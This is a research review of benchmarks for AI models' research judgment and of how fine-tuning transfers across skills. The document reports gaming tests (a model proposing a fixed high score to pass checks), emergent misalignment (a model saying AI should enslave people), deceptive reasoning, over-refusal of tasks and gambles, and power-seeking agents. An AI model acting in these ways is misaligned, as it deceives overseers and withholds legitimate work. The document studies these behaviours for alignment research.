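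This suggests that a developer can improve conceptual reasoning somewhat separately from other abilities, which is what people who want to train it for safety work hope. But the separation looks small compared with the general trend, in which scores for companies' most capable models have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. On the smaller 2025 dataset, Cooper and colleagues found that scores correlated well with general capability. Fable 5's result is also slightly uncertain, because Opus 5 answered the questions Fable 5 refused.

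### Choosing experiments and seeing the results

TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn released in October 2026, uses measured results instead of expert opinion. Its eight tasks include choosing training data, training small language models and fine-tuning existing ones. Two of its subjects, predicting human preferences and protecting models from hostile prompts, could equally well come from safety research. Each model makes six attempts at each task, with 40 hours of computing per attempt, and Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code.

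Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. A model that matches the expert's score in half the computing time gets a multiplier of 2 for that run. If the model never catches up, they check how long the expert took to reach the model's final score. If the expert took 10 hours and the model took 40, the model's multiplier is 0.25. They then average the multipliers over attempts and tasks.

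Claude Opus 5.5 came first with a multiplier of 2.3, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 1.7, GPT-6 Astra at 1.6 and Claude Opus 5 at 1.3. The other 16 models fell short of the experts. Opus 5.5's final scores were only about 14 percent better than the experts', so its advantage lies mostly in reaching good results sooner. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

The multipliers are uncertain, mostly because there were only eight tasks. The 95 percent range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The ranking is more reliable than the individual figures because nearly all the models faced the same eight tasks. It barely changed when Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results as if each run had lasted 10 hours.

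TasteVal's tasks, however, give the researcher a quick, accurate score after each submission, which safety researchers and philosophers rarely get. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, but it is large enough to take seriously. Capabilities researchers who plan years ahead don't get quick scores either, so judgment from safety or philosophy may be more useful to them than TasteVal could show.

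The winning entries weren't very original. Fable 5.0 compared 540 of the models' final submissions with the existing literature and found none with a truly new component. Most of the better ones combined known techniques. Human experts didn't produce anything the classifier counted as new either, so the lack of originality may be due to the 40-hour project length as much as to the use of AI.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how well models predict results, since a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. They took 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks and asked models to predict each one's score from its description and the earlier results in the same run. Predicting the same score as the last experiment gives an average error of 0.61, measured against the usual change between experiments. Random variation keeps the error from falling below about 0.21. Models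 have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. If progress continues at the same rate, they will close 90 percent of it around October 2030, with a 95 percent range of October 2029 to December 2031.

### Coming up with experiments and ideas

In TASTE, models choose between other people's options, and in TasteVal they work on a problem someone else has set. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave models more freedom. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments for each. They predicted whether each experiment would pass a threshold they had set themselves, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. Other AI agents then tried to run all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three models judged the results.

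When each model worked alone, Opus 5.5 did best, averaging 3.3 experiments out of five that the judges considered sound, valuable and new. The averages were 3.0 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 2.6 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.4 for Fable 5.1. Two smaller models, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3, averaged 0.7 and 0.1. But the models ranked very differently on experiments that went beyond the paper in a way few researchers would have thought of. These made up 21 of GPT-6 Astra's 35 experiments, 3 of Fable 5.1's 35 and 2 of Opus 5.5's 30.

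The models had good ideas for experiments but were much less impressive at choosing among them, which is also part of research taste. A model's first choice was the one the judges valued most in 38 percent of cases, against 20 percent for a random pick. But always taking the experiment the model wrote down first would have done about as well, so this isn't clear evidence that the models can select well. They tended to write down their most obvious experiments first and to rank them highest.

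Kanke also had all six models forecast the results of the same experiments. By the Brier score, where lower is better, the four larger models scored between 0.179 and 0.192, and the two smaller ones scored 0.205 and 0.216. Using the pass rate of experiments on the other papers as the forecast would have scored 0.240. This looks like a general difference between large and small models, with the large ones too close together to rank. No human took part in any of the judging, and two of the three judges, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were also among the models being judged.

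A model can also resemble human researchers without being good at research. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write proposals from the literature through 2025, then compared them with papers that researchers in the same fields published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models' ideas matched those in the human papers only 18 percent as often as the human papers matched each other. The matches were much more often in problems and motivations than in methods.

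Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, matched the most human ideas of the six models, so a test based on what researchers will do next would have ranked it first. But its proposals came last in a blind review by 11 people with experience of reviewing papers, with an overall rating of 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few human ideas but had the highest rating of any model, 46.9, close to the 49.5 for human papers. One possible explanation is that vague proposals are easier to match.

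### The same models on different tests

Reported results on more than one of these tests are available for twelve models. The table gives their TASTE scores under two sets of instructions, both of which include the same marking guide. In the main version, models predict which proposal a particular researcher preferred, and in the other they say which proposal they think is better.

| Model | TASTE, predicting a researcher's choice (%) | TASTE, own choice (%) | TasteVal multiplier | Other results |
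|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 60 | Not tested | 98% on the Conceptual Reasoning Index's decision theory questions |
| Kimi K3 | 59 | 60 | 0.45 | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56 | 62 | Not tested | 39 out of 100 from IdeaTaste's reviewers |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55 | 55 | 0.84 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54 | 46 | 0.12 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51 | 62 | 1.29 | 73.6 on the Conceptual Reasoning Index |
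| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 47 | 0.50 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 47 | 0.59 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45 | 50 | 0.40 | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 2.30 | 3.3 good experiments out of 5 in rTaste |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not tested | Not tested | 1.72 | 2.4 out of 5 in rTaste |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | Not tested | 1.60 | 2.6 out of 5 in rTaste |

Seven of the models have both a TASTE score and a TasteVal multiplier. A rank correlation shows how similar their order is on the two tests, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse:

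rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Opus 5, for example, ranks first of the seven on TasteVal and fourth on the main version of TASTE, so the squared difference between its ranks is 9. The seven squared differences add up to 52, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − 312 ÷ 336 = 0.07. On the face of it, models that are better at judging safety proposals are not noticeably better at choosing experiments.

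With seven models, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.8. Most of the disagreement comes from two models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is first on TASTE but fifth on TasteVal, and Opus 4.5 is third on TASTE but last on TasteVal. Among the other five, the correlation is 0.8. There is no good reason to exclude those two, but a result that depends so much on them is weak evidence.

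The instructions affect the results almost as much. When models are asked which proposal they themselves think is better, Opus 5's score rises from 51 to 62 percent, Opus 4.5's falls from 54 to 46, and the correlation with TasteVal is about 0.6. This may be the fairer comparison, since giving its own opinion is arguably closer to what a model does when it chooses an experiment. But chance could also easily produce a correlation of 0.6 with seven models, and it would be wrong to prefer this result just because it fits the idea of a shared skill.

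The other overlaps include too few models to help much. Opus 5.5 came first on TasteVal and also proposed the most good experiments in Kanke's test when models worked alone, but Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra ranked in the opposite order on the two tests. Opus 5 led the Conceptual Reasoning Index in August and came fourth of 20 on TasteVal, behind three models that the August comparison doesn't list. This fits the idea that good judges of arguments also choose good experiments, but it is only one model. The published results cover only models available by early October 2026, and newer models may show a different pattern.

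### Separate skills, noise or different labels?

The most obvious explanation for a correlation near zero is that judging safety proposals and choosing experiments are separate skills. Kimi K3's results are the best evidence for this. Baig and colleagues tried several prompts on TASTE, with and without the marking guide and examples of researchers' judgments, and Kimi K3 scored between 58 and 66 percent with every one. The prompts all used the same 92 pairs, so these scores aren't independent, but no other model in both tests was so consistent. Opus 5's TASTE scores ranged from 35 to 62 percent depending on the prompt, yet it used computing time almost three times as efficiently as Kimi K3 on TasteVal.

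Noise could also produce the same low correlation even if both tests measured a single ability. The standard formula for this is:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

Reliability is the share of the variation in models' scores that reflects real differences between the models. If it is 0.9 for TasteVal and 0.2 for TASTE, a perfect true correlation would appear as about √(0.9 × 0.2) = 0.42, and with only seven models, an observed correlation of 0.07 wouldn't be surprising. Even 0.2 may be too high, because the spread of TASTE scores is very close to what guessing would produce. About 625 independent pairs would reduce the standard error to 2 points, which would make a ranking of models much more meaningful.

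The labels may also matter, because a model that is good at predicting what experts like will do better on TASTE and LMCA, whatever the field. Llama 4 Scout's results show that resemblance to researchers can be a poor guide to quality. In Kanke's test, the AI judges tended to rank obvious follow-up experiments higher, so even judges who have seen the results may reward familiarity.

Researchers could separate the effect of the field from the effect of the labels by having the same models judge both safety and capabilities experiments. In each field, they would score the models' judgments against expert opinion and against measured results. If the models that matched expert opinion in one field also matched it in the other, but didn't predict results well in either, the labels would explain the low correlation better than the fields do.

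Noise is the most convincing explanation for the 0.07, because the size of TASTE guarantees a lot of noise, and that alone would be enough to explain the result. The labels do differ, but nobody has measured how much that affects this comparison. The case for separate skills depends mostly on Kimi K3 and on the companies whose strongest models weren't their best at conceptual reasoning. These are good reasons to think the skills can differ a little, but they don't show that the skills are unrelated.

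### Controlling for general capability

A high correlation also wouldn't settle whether research taste transfers, because general capability could explain it. The usual measure of general capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Jaffe and Sherburn found that these scores account for 95 percent of the variation in the logarithm of models' TasteVal multipliers, if the trend is allowed to steepen at GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

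For two of OpenAI's older models, o1 and o3, general capability alone predicts the difference in the multiplier quite well. Epoch AI puts o1 at 142.7 on its index of general capability and o3 at 147.1. In that range, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points, so o3's should be about 2^(4.4 ÷ 15.7) = 1.2 times o1's. Jaffe and Sherburn measured 0.07 for o1 and 0.08 for o3, which is 1.1 times as high.

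A fit this close leaves very little variation for a specific skill to explain, but it doesn't prove that general capability causes taste. A model's release date predicts its multiplier just as well, accounting for 96 percent of the variation, because almost everything about leading models has improved over the same period.

To control for general capability, researchers would compare how far each model's safety judgment and experiment choice are above or below what its general score predicts. In a simple case, suppose each of the two skills has a correlation of 0.8 with general capability. They would then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other even if they had nothing else in common. If researchers observed 0.75, the correlation left after removing general capability would be:

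(0.75 − 0.64) ÷ √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.8²)) = 0.11 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 0.3

A correlation of 0.75 would therefore fall to 0.3, and researchers would need about 85 models to have a good chance of distinguishing that from zero. There aren't that many leading models, and many are closely related. Five of the seven models with both scores are versions of Claude Opus, which probably share much of their training data and methods, so counting them as independent would exaggerate the evidence. The general score also needs to be accurate, because any general ability it misses will look like a special link between the two skills.

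Comparing models of similar general capability but different training would be more useful than adding models from the same trend. Fable 5 and Opus 5 are an obvious pair, since one did better on TASTE's main version and the other on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. But Jaffe and Sherburn had to leave Fable 5 out of TasteVal because it refused most of the tasks.

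## When a language model is fine-tuned on one kind of problem, what else improves?

All of a language model's skills depend on the same weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. Training it on safety proposals will therefore change how it chooses capabilities experiments at least slightly, for better or worse. Fine-tuning experiments on other skills give some idea of when to expect an improvement.

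### How training on one task affects another

Each task has a loss, a number that is lower when the model does better. The gradient of the loss lists how fast it rises as each weight increases. A training step on task A moves the weights against A's gradient by an amount that depends on the step size, η. For any other task B:

change in B's loss ≈ −η × (gradient of A · gradient of B)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. When the sum is positive, both tasks change the weights in mostly the same direction, and training on A improves B.

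If a model has only two weights and A's gradient is (2, 1), a step of size 0.1 on A lowers the first weight by 0.2 and the second by 0.1, and A's loss falls by about 0.1 × (2 × 2 + 1 × 1) = 0.5. If B's gradient is (1, 1), B's loss falls by about 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 1) = 0.3, so the transfer ratio for this step is 0.6. If B's gradient is (1, −4) instead, the dot product is 2 − 4 = −2, and B's loss rises by about 0.2. The first weight still moves in the direction that lowers B's loss, but B's loss is more sensitive to the second weight, which moves the wrong way.

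The approximation only holds for small steps. In the helpful case, suppose both weights start at 0 and B's loss is half the squared distance from the point (−1, −1). The loss starts at 1, and the step lowers it to 0.725, close to the predicted 0.7. According to the formula, a step fifteen times as large should lower the loss by 4.5, but it raises it to 2.125 because the weights overshoot the point that is best for B. A long run of small steps on A can overshoot in the same way. Gradients also change during training, and a lower loss doesn't always mean more correct answers.

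*Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* found that training a model on code improved its mathematics, while training it on mathematics slightly hurt its code. A single small training step can't explain this difference, because the dot product is the same whichever task comes first. The formula is still a useful guide to what might transfer. Rewarding a model for noticing that a safety proposal lacks a baseline probably strengthens weights that would also help with capabilities proposals, but rewarding it for favoring one researcher's preferred technique probably doesn't.

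### Mathematics and logic puzzles

In the controlled experiment by Huan and colleagues, reinforcement learning on mathematics almost doubled a model's average mathematics score and improved its answers on science, coding, planning and medicine. Another copy was trained on the same problems by imitating a larger model's solutions. It gained nearly as much in mathematics but got worse at coding and medicine. The two copies differed even more on tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. The average score on four of these tests was 45.7 before training, 53.2 after reinforcement learning and 21.1 after imitation.

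Imitation raises the probability of every word in the teacher's answer, including phrasing that doesn't affect whether the answer is right, and these changes can damage other skills. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens whatever distinguishes the model's better answers from its worse ones. If all the answers in a group get the same score, the weights don't change. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes models trained by several rounds of reinforcement learning, adds that useful old habits keep appearing in the model's answers and earning rewards, whereas imitation gives no practice at skills missing from the new examples.

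Measurements inside the models partly support this explanation. Huan and colleagues found that on mathematics questions, imitation had shifted the model's internal activity about twice as far as reinforcement learning had. Reinforcement learning mainly changed how often the model used logical words such as "but" and "so", while imitation changed many words unrelated to the task. But the size of the shift can't be the whole explanation, because on the tests that need little reasoning, the internal shifts were almost equal (38.2 and 36.9) even though the scores were 21.1 and 53.2.

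In 2025, Tian Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth. The model then did better on two mathematics competitions, although the puzzles contained no mathematics.

Mathematics training improved other skills much less when the model could already reason well. One of the models in *Nemotron-Cascade*, with 8 billion parameters, had already learned from millions of worked solutions before its round of reinforcement learning on mathematics. That round raised its score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 72.3 to 80.2, but its coding score rose by only 2.2 points and its science score fell by 1.4. The developers attribute most of the changes outside mathematics to noise. They also say that coding improved less than in an earlier project because these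 models already had strong general reasoning. Huan and colleagues found wide gains in a model that had only been through pretraining, so their results may be a poor guide to what would happen with a leading model today.

### Open-ended tasks

Safety and philosophical judgment have no answer key, so experiments that train a model on open-ended tasks and then test its technical skills are more relevant. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports one such experiment. Before the mathematics round, an RLHF round trained the model on people's preferences, with prompts about mathematics and competitive programming removed. The 8-billion-parameter model still improved at both, with an especially large gain in coding.

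The developers attribute this mainly to the model repeating itself less and finishing its reasoning within the length limit. Those changes would help with almost any hard problem, but they aren't improvements in judgment. The reward model that predicted those preferences had also learned from technical answers, including code, so the model could have gained some technical knowledge through the rewards. When the developers left the mathematics prompts in, the final mathematics score was about 2 percent lower because the reward model was unreliable on mathematics. A developer who trains a model's judgment on expert opinion has the same problem wherever the experts are unreliable.

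Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on open-ended science questions. They used AI to turn scientific and technical documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria, such as stating a method's limitations. The model received only the question, and a second model with access to the source passage and the rubric gave its answer partial credit for each criterion. On new questions, this training raised the model's share of the available credit from 26.1 to 71.7 percent, while training it to imitate sample answers raised the share only to 41.8 percent.

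The table compares these gains with those from training on mathematics, in points.

| Training | Gain on the trained task | Science questions | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics by reinforcement, raw model | 26.1 | +15.1 | +10.9 | Trained |
| Mathematics by imitation, same raw model | 22.1 | +13.3 | −7.8 | Trained |
| Mathematics by reinforcement, model that already reasons well | 7.9 | −1.4 | +2.2 | Trained |
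| Human preferences, before that model's mathematics round | 18.2 | +3.1 | +10.6 | +3.5 |
| Rubrics for science questions | 45.6 | +8.1 | Not tested | +2.8 |

The rubric training has transfer ratios of about 0.18 for science and 0.06 for mathematics. These could be too low, because Bhattarai and colleagues used the same judge in training and testing, and part of the 45.6-point gain may come from learning what this judge scores highly. If so, the real improvement on the trained task was smaller and the ratios should be higher.

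The science gain is also hard to interpret. On the larger version of the science test, the model got 39 more questions right out of 448, which is unlikely to be lucky guessing. But it had started at chance on these four-option questions. It may have been unable to answer them, or have known some of the answers but failed to give them in the required form. Bhattarai and colleagues did only one training run, and another could have turned out differently.

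Open-ended training can also make a model worse at other tasks. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, preference training lowered the model's score on a test of following exact instructions, such as word limits, from 66.3 to 45.5. The paper attributes the drop to similar prompts in training and testing, combined with rewards for pleasing answers that sometimes conflicted with following the instructions exactly. Two tasks that use the same weights but reward opposite behaviour will have a strongly negative dot product. Safety and capabilities proposals also look alike, but the right verdicts sometimes differ, for instance on whether a further test is worth running. A model trained only on safety proposals could therefore get worse at judging capabilities proposals.

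### How dispositions spread

Training can change a model's dispositions, or how it tends to behave, as well as what it can do. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Some said that AI should enslave people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

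The effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code, but its other behaviour didn't get worse. Other researchers have since used this deliberately, by telling a model to misbehave during training so that it misbehaves less once the instruction is removed.

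In 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour spreads in the same way (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*). They wrote conversations in twelve fields that called for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded the model for showing the traits. A comparison model had the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The model trained on the conversations did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 outside tests of alignment, safety and health, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

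Another model had the special training only in health conversations and did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests. On a test with coding tasks that can't be completed honestly, the trained model scored 40.0 percent for avoiding cheating, compared with 13.6 percent for the comparison model. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning was 66.3 percent, compared with 59.5 percent.

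The rewards mattered more than the subject of the conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues found no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests when they kept the conversations from all twelve fields but rewarded ordinary helpfulness. The model rewarded for the traits refused 23.9 percent of requests on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2 percent, but refusals don't explain its better scores. When neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

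They also compared existing OpenAI models and found an average rank correlation of only about 0.11 between scores on different alignment tests. So training can spread a disposition widely even when scores on the tests that measure it are barely correlated across models. The near-zero correlation between models' scores on safety judgment and experiment choice is therefore weak evidence of how training on one would affect the other.

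How far bad behaviour spreads also depends on a model's earlier training. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. A model with no earlier reinforcement learning then scored 0.35 lower on a health test marked from 0 to 1, and 0.46 lower on general alignment questions. A model whose reinforcement learning had included beneficial training dropped almost as much on health, by 0.31, but only by 0.07 on the alignment questions. Some of that protection might have come from the ordinary part of the reinforcement learning, which the first model also lacked.

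### Why a skill may not spread like a disposition

A popular explanation for these results is that a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of people, and later training selects which kind the assistant will be. Training on secretly insecure code makes a malicious assistant more likely, which affects answers on every subject. In the gradient account, the weights that set the assistant's character matter for every task, so changing them by training on health conversations also changes how the model behaves when it writes code.

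Choosing a good experiment takes more than the right character. A model can play a brilliant researcher, but only with the knowledge and reasoning ability it already has. Making it more honest won't teach it which training tricks keep working in larger models.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models on a disposition and then tested their conceptual judgment, which few studies have done. They wanted AI agents to prefer a modest, safe reward to a small chance of a huge one, because a misaligned agent with this preference might accept payment to cooperate instead of trying to seize power. They wrote twelve descriptions of a risk-averse character. For each one, they gave the description to one copy of the model in its prompt and trained a second copy, which didn't see the description, to answer like the first. The training used 960 open-ended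 situations, including decisions about research computing.

The training made two of Google's Gemma models much more cautious, and much of this carried over to test questions about computing time. But it didn't measurably change how well they rated critiques of arguments on LMCA. The larger model's average rating error was 0.318 before training and between 0.310 and 0.324 afterwards, depending on the description, all within the margin of error of the original score. Training on an unrelated character, who looks after a small town's mineral collection, did make both models worse at rating critiques, and the larger model's error rose to 0.347.

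Dhoot and colleagues show that a disposition can spread to many kinds of decision without changing conceptual judgment. They weren't trying to improve reasoning, so their result doesn't show that training in philosophy would fail to improve it.

### Habits of care and scepticism

Some parts of research taste are more like habits than knowledge. For example, a model may be able to explain why it should repeat a noisy experiment but rarely do so. Training that rewards care in safety research might strengthen that habit in all of the model's work, including capabilities research.

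One of Jagadeesh and colleagues' examples is close to a capabilities problem. A user wants to improve a program that detects attacks on people's identity, but the supplied tests check only that the program reports a high score. The comparison model suggested making the program return a fixed high score without training anything. The model with the beneficial training suggested inspecting the labels, training a real classifier and measuring its predictions. In this case, honesty and good experimental practice required much the same behaviour.

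The model trained on all twelve fields also scored higher than the comparison model on technical tests. It got 76.2 percent versus 71.5 on a graduate science test, and 30.5 percent versus 23.4 on a demanding software engineering test. Its gain in mathematics was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Its trait score rose by 20.1 points, so the transfer ratios were about 0.23 for science and 0.35 for software, although a point on a trait rubric isn't really the same unit as a point on a coding test.

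This is the most direct evidence here that training meant for safety can improve technical work, and the ratio for software is fairly large. A model that stops looking for ways to cheat may put more effort into solving the problem. But the conversations covered science and engineering, so the model could have learned something technical from them. Ordinary differences between training runs might also explain some of the gain. Testing the health-only model on the same science and software problems would help show whether better habits are enough to produce the gain.

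Training can also make a habit too strong. Dhoot and colleagues used character descriptions that instructed the models to accept small risks that were clearly worthwhile. But one trained version of the larger Gemma model turned down all 64 favourable gambles in one test, although the untrained model had accepted every one. When it had to decide how much of a budget to put into a gamble, its median answer was zero, while the best amount was typically about 13 percent. Every answer was closest to what a far too cautious agent would choose. This was the worst case, and the selected versions of the two Qwen models in the same test accepted nearly all the favourable gambles. Still, a model with this fault would turn down many small experiments that are unlikely to work but would be valuable if they did.

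Training a model to have one disposition can also change others. After training for risk aversion, all four models chose smaller immediate rewards over larger later ones more often. On the larger Qwen model, the share of these choices rose from 33 percent to an average of 72 percent. The mineral collector version reached 53 percent, so part of the change came from the training procedure rather than from risk aversion. A laboratory would not want this preference in a model that decides whether to fund research with a distant payoff.

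### Elicitation or new learning?

Fine-tuning can improve a model's score on an untrained task by teaching it something new or by eliciting ability it already had. Testing the model with the best available prompt, before and after training, helps distinguish the two. Suppose a model scores 50 on a test of choosing experiments, or 56 with the best prompt. After training on safety proposals, it scores 55 without the prompt. If it still scores only 56 with the prompt, the training mostly elicited existing ability. If it now scores 61 with the prompt, the model has probably learned something that prompting couldn't supply.

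Elicitation should help many unrelated tasks at once if a shared problem, such as rambling or failing to give an answer in the right form, was holding them back. The gains should shrink once other training has fixed that problem. New learning should help most on tasks with similar content, and more varied examples should keep improving the result.

Much of the wide transfer in these experiments looks like elicitation of abilities the models already had. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning and two versions of imitation all raised the planning score from 10.7 to between 65 and 70, which suggests that the raw model had an easily fixed problem with that test. Preference training made reasoning more concise, and Bhattarai and colleagues' model scored at chance on its science test before training. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, the model that could already reason well improved a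 lot in mathematics after its mathematics round but little elsewhere, as one would expect if earlier training had already brought out most of its general ability.

But an ability that prompting brings out isn't always easy to train. When the prompt described a risk-averse character, all four of Dhoot and colleagues' models made the desired choice about 83 to 89 percent of the time. After training, without the description, the best versions of the two Gemma models reached 86 and 91 percent, but the best versions of the two Qwen models reached only 54 and 39 percent. The Gemma models barely changed early in training and then improved sharply, so slow progress doesn't prove that a model is learning something entirely new.

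Elicitation can also make later training faster, a benefit that Thorndike and Woodworth thought possible in people. *Nemotron-Cascade* found that models needed far fewer steps of mathematics training when they had preference training first.

Leading models have already had a lot of reinforcement learning, so they probably have less to gain from general fixes such as more concise reasoning. They may still have learned good research practices that they don't use by default. If training on safety proposals got a model to repeat noisy experiments, but a reminder in the prompt did the same, the training would have given capabilities researchers very little beyond what the reminder could.

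## Does a model trained to judge research in one field judge it better in others?

Training a model to judge research in one field improves its judgment in others to some extent, at least when the task is to guess which of two papers will get more citations. Tong and colleagues trained language models on pairs of computer science papers, and the models also got better at judging papers in mathematics, physics and several other fields. The transfer ratios for their main models are mostly above 0.5. But part of the improvement comes from the models answering more consistently. The fields tested did not include philosophy.

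### Learning from citations

Tong and colleagues started with 2.1 million papers posted to the archive arXiv by the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and citation rates differ between fields. The more cited paper in each pair had to lead by at least 8 citations and by at least 30 percent of its own total. A paper with 20 citations could be paired with one that had 12, but a paper with 100 couldn't be paired with one that had 80.

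The training set had 720,341 pairs of papers, and the model saw only their titles, abstracts and dates. The 1,000 test pairs came from papers outside the training set and had wider citation gaps than the training pairs. Each gap was at least 32 citations and at least half the more-cited paper's total.

To measure transfer between fields, the researchers trained separate copies on only the 75,530 computer science pairs. The table shows the gains in percentage points for three models from Qwen, a family of open models, with transfer ratios from computer science in brackets. "Other fields" covers economics, finance, statistics, electrical engineering and quantitative biology.

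| Model and training | Computer science | Mathematics | Physics | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, computer science only | 17.3 | 6.9 (0.40) | 8.8 (0.51) | 10.1 (0.58) |
| Qwen3-4B, all fields | 20.6 | 11.8 | 22.4 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, computer science only | 9.3 | 3.4 (0.37) | 6.5 (0.70) | 7.2 (0.77) |
| Qwen3-30B, all fields | 10.1 | 9.8 | 16.8 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, computer science only | 21.0 | 13.7 (0.65) | 18.8 (0.90) | 18.7 (0.89) |
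| Qwen2.5-32B, all fields | 20.2 | 13.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |

Training Qwen3-4B on computer science alone produced 58 percent of the gain from training on all fields in mathematics, 39 percent in physics and 51 percent elsewhere. The low ratio for mathematics is partly due to a high starting score of 71.1 percent, which left less room to improve. Computer science training removed 24 percent of the model's errors in mathematics but only 18 percent of those in physics. With about 250 test pairs per field, differences of 3 or 4 points could also be chance.

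The gap nearly closes for Qwen2.5-32B. It averaged 81.8 percent over the whole test after training on computer science alone and 81.5 percent after training on all fields, although the full training set has almost ten times as many pairs, most of them in physics. Training on physics papers apparently added little to what the large model learned from computer science papers. The model may already have had enough knowledge of physics and needed only practice at the task.

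Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family seem to gain less from training on all fields instead of just computer science. The 14-billion-parameter version also did about as well with either training set, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 72.2 percent after training on computer science and 76.6 percent after training on all fields. Qwen3-30B looks like an exception, but it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time.

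Leading models are probably much larger than any of these, so judgment might transfer between sciences even more completely in them. They may also have less to gain from training on the task, since GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6 percent without it, about the same as the trained Qwen2.5-32B.

Tong and colleagues trained a model on computer science, which includes machine learning, and tested how well it judged research in other fields. Training a model only on physics or economics and testing it on computer science would have been more informative here, because transfer can differ by direction, as it did between code and mathematics.

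### Better judgment or just steadier answers?

An answer counts in these tests only if the model picks the same paper after the two swap places. The score is therefore a product:

score = share of pairs with the same answer in both orders × share of those answers that are correct

A model that always picks the paper it reads first scores 0 percent, and one that guesses separately each time scores 25 percent (0.5 × 0.5). A model that guesses once per pair and picks the same paper in both orders scores 50 percent. Training can therefore double a guessing model's score by making its answers consistent, without improving its judgment.

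This clearly happened in the weakest models. The untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 5.3 percent in physics, far worse than guessing, and training on computer science raised its score to 52.4 percent. Its transfer ratio of 0.91 is therefore very weak evidence about research judgment.

The ratios for Qwen3-4B may be too high for the same reason. If 5 points of its gain in every field came from steadier answers, the ratio for physics without those points would be 3.8 ÷ 12.3 = 0.31 instead of 0.51.

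Greater consistency when the papers are swapped probably can't explain all of Qwen2.5-32B's improvement. Before training, it failed on 39.7 percent of the physics pairs. If it had changed its answer after the swap in every failure, deciding each of those pairs with a single coin toss would have gained about 19.9 points, slightly more than its actual gain of 18.8. But it must have chosen the wrong paper in both orders on some pairs. If those mistakes made up 15 of the 39.7 points, coin tosses on the rest would have gained only about 12, leaving about 6 for better judgment. The model might also have tended toward the right paper on some of the pairs where it changed its answer, in which case training brought out judgment it already had.

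The models did not become better at reasoning in general. After training on all fields, Qwen3-4B's scores on five standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics changed by no more than 0.6 points. A skill can evidently spread to new fields but still apply to only one kind of task, and choosing between two abstracts is a different kind of task from designing an experiment.

### Popularity and prestige

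Papers can be highly cited because their topics are popular as well as because their ideas are good. In one example, the trained judge ranked a paper on an optimization method above one on producing training data, partly on the grounds that optimization methods would stay relevant for longer. That is a reasonable guess about citations, but it doesn't help predict whether either method works, which is mostly what a laboratory needs to know when choosing its next training run.

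Tong and colleagues tested several simple versions of this objection on models trained on all fields. They compared papers linked to the same computer scientist, then papers on closely matched topics. Both Qwen3 models still improved by 8 to 12 points, so they had learned more than which authors and topics are famous.

The researchers also replaced citations with other measures. Qwen3-4B improved by 14.1 points at predicting which of two submissions to a machine-learning conference got better reviews, though each pair had one paper from the top tenth and one from the bottom tenth. It improved almost as much, by 12.2 points, at predicting which paper got more attention online. These gains suggest that the model learned something about quality, but that part of what it learned was popularity.

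The Qwen3 models gained little on biology. After training on all the arXiv fields, Qwen3-4B gained 3.1 points on 160 pairs of papers from a separate biology archive, about 16 percent of its overall gain of 19.2 points. That is a difference of only five pairs, too few to show that it improved at all. Qwen3-30B gained 5.6 points. Qwen2.5-32B gained 21.3, but it started at 46.9 percent, so much of that gain could come from steadier answers.

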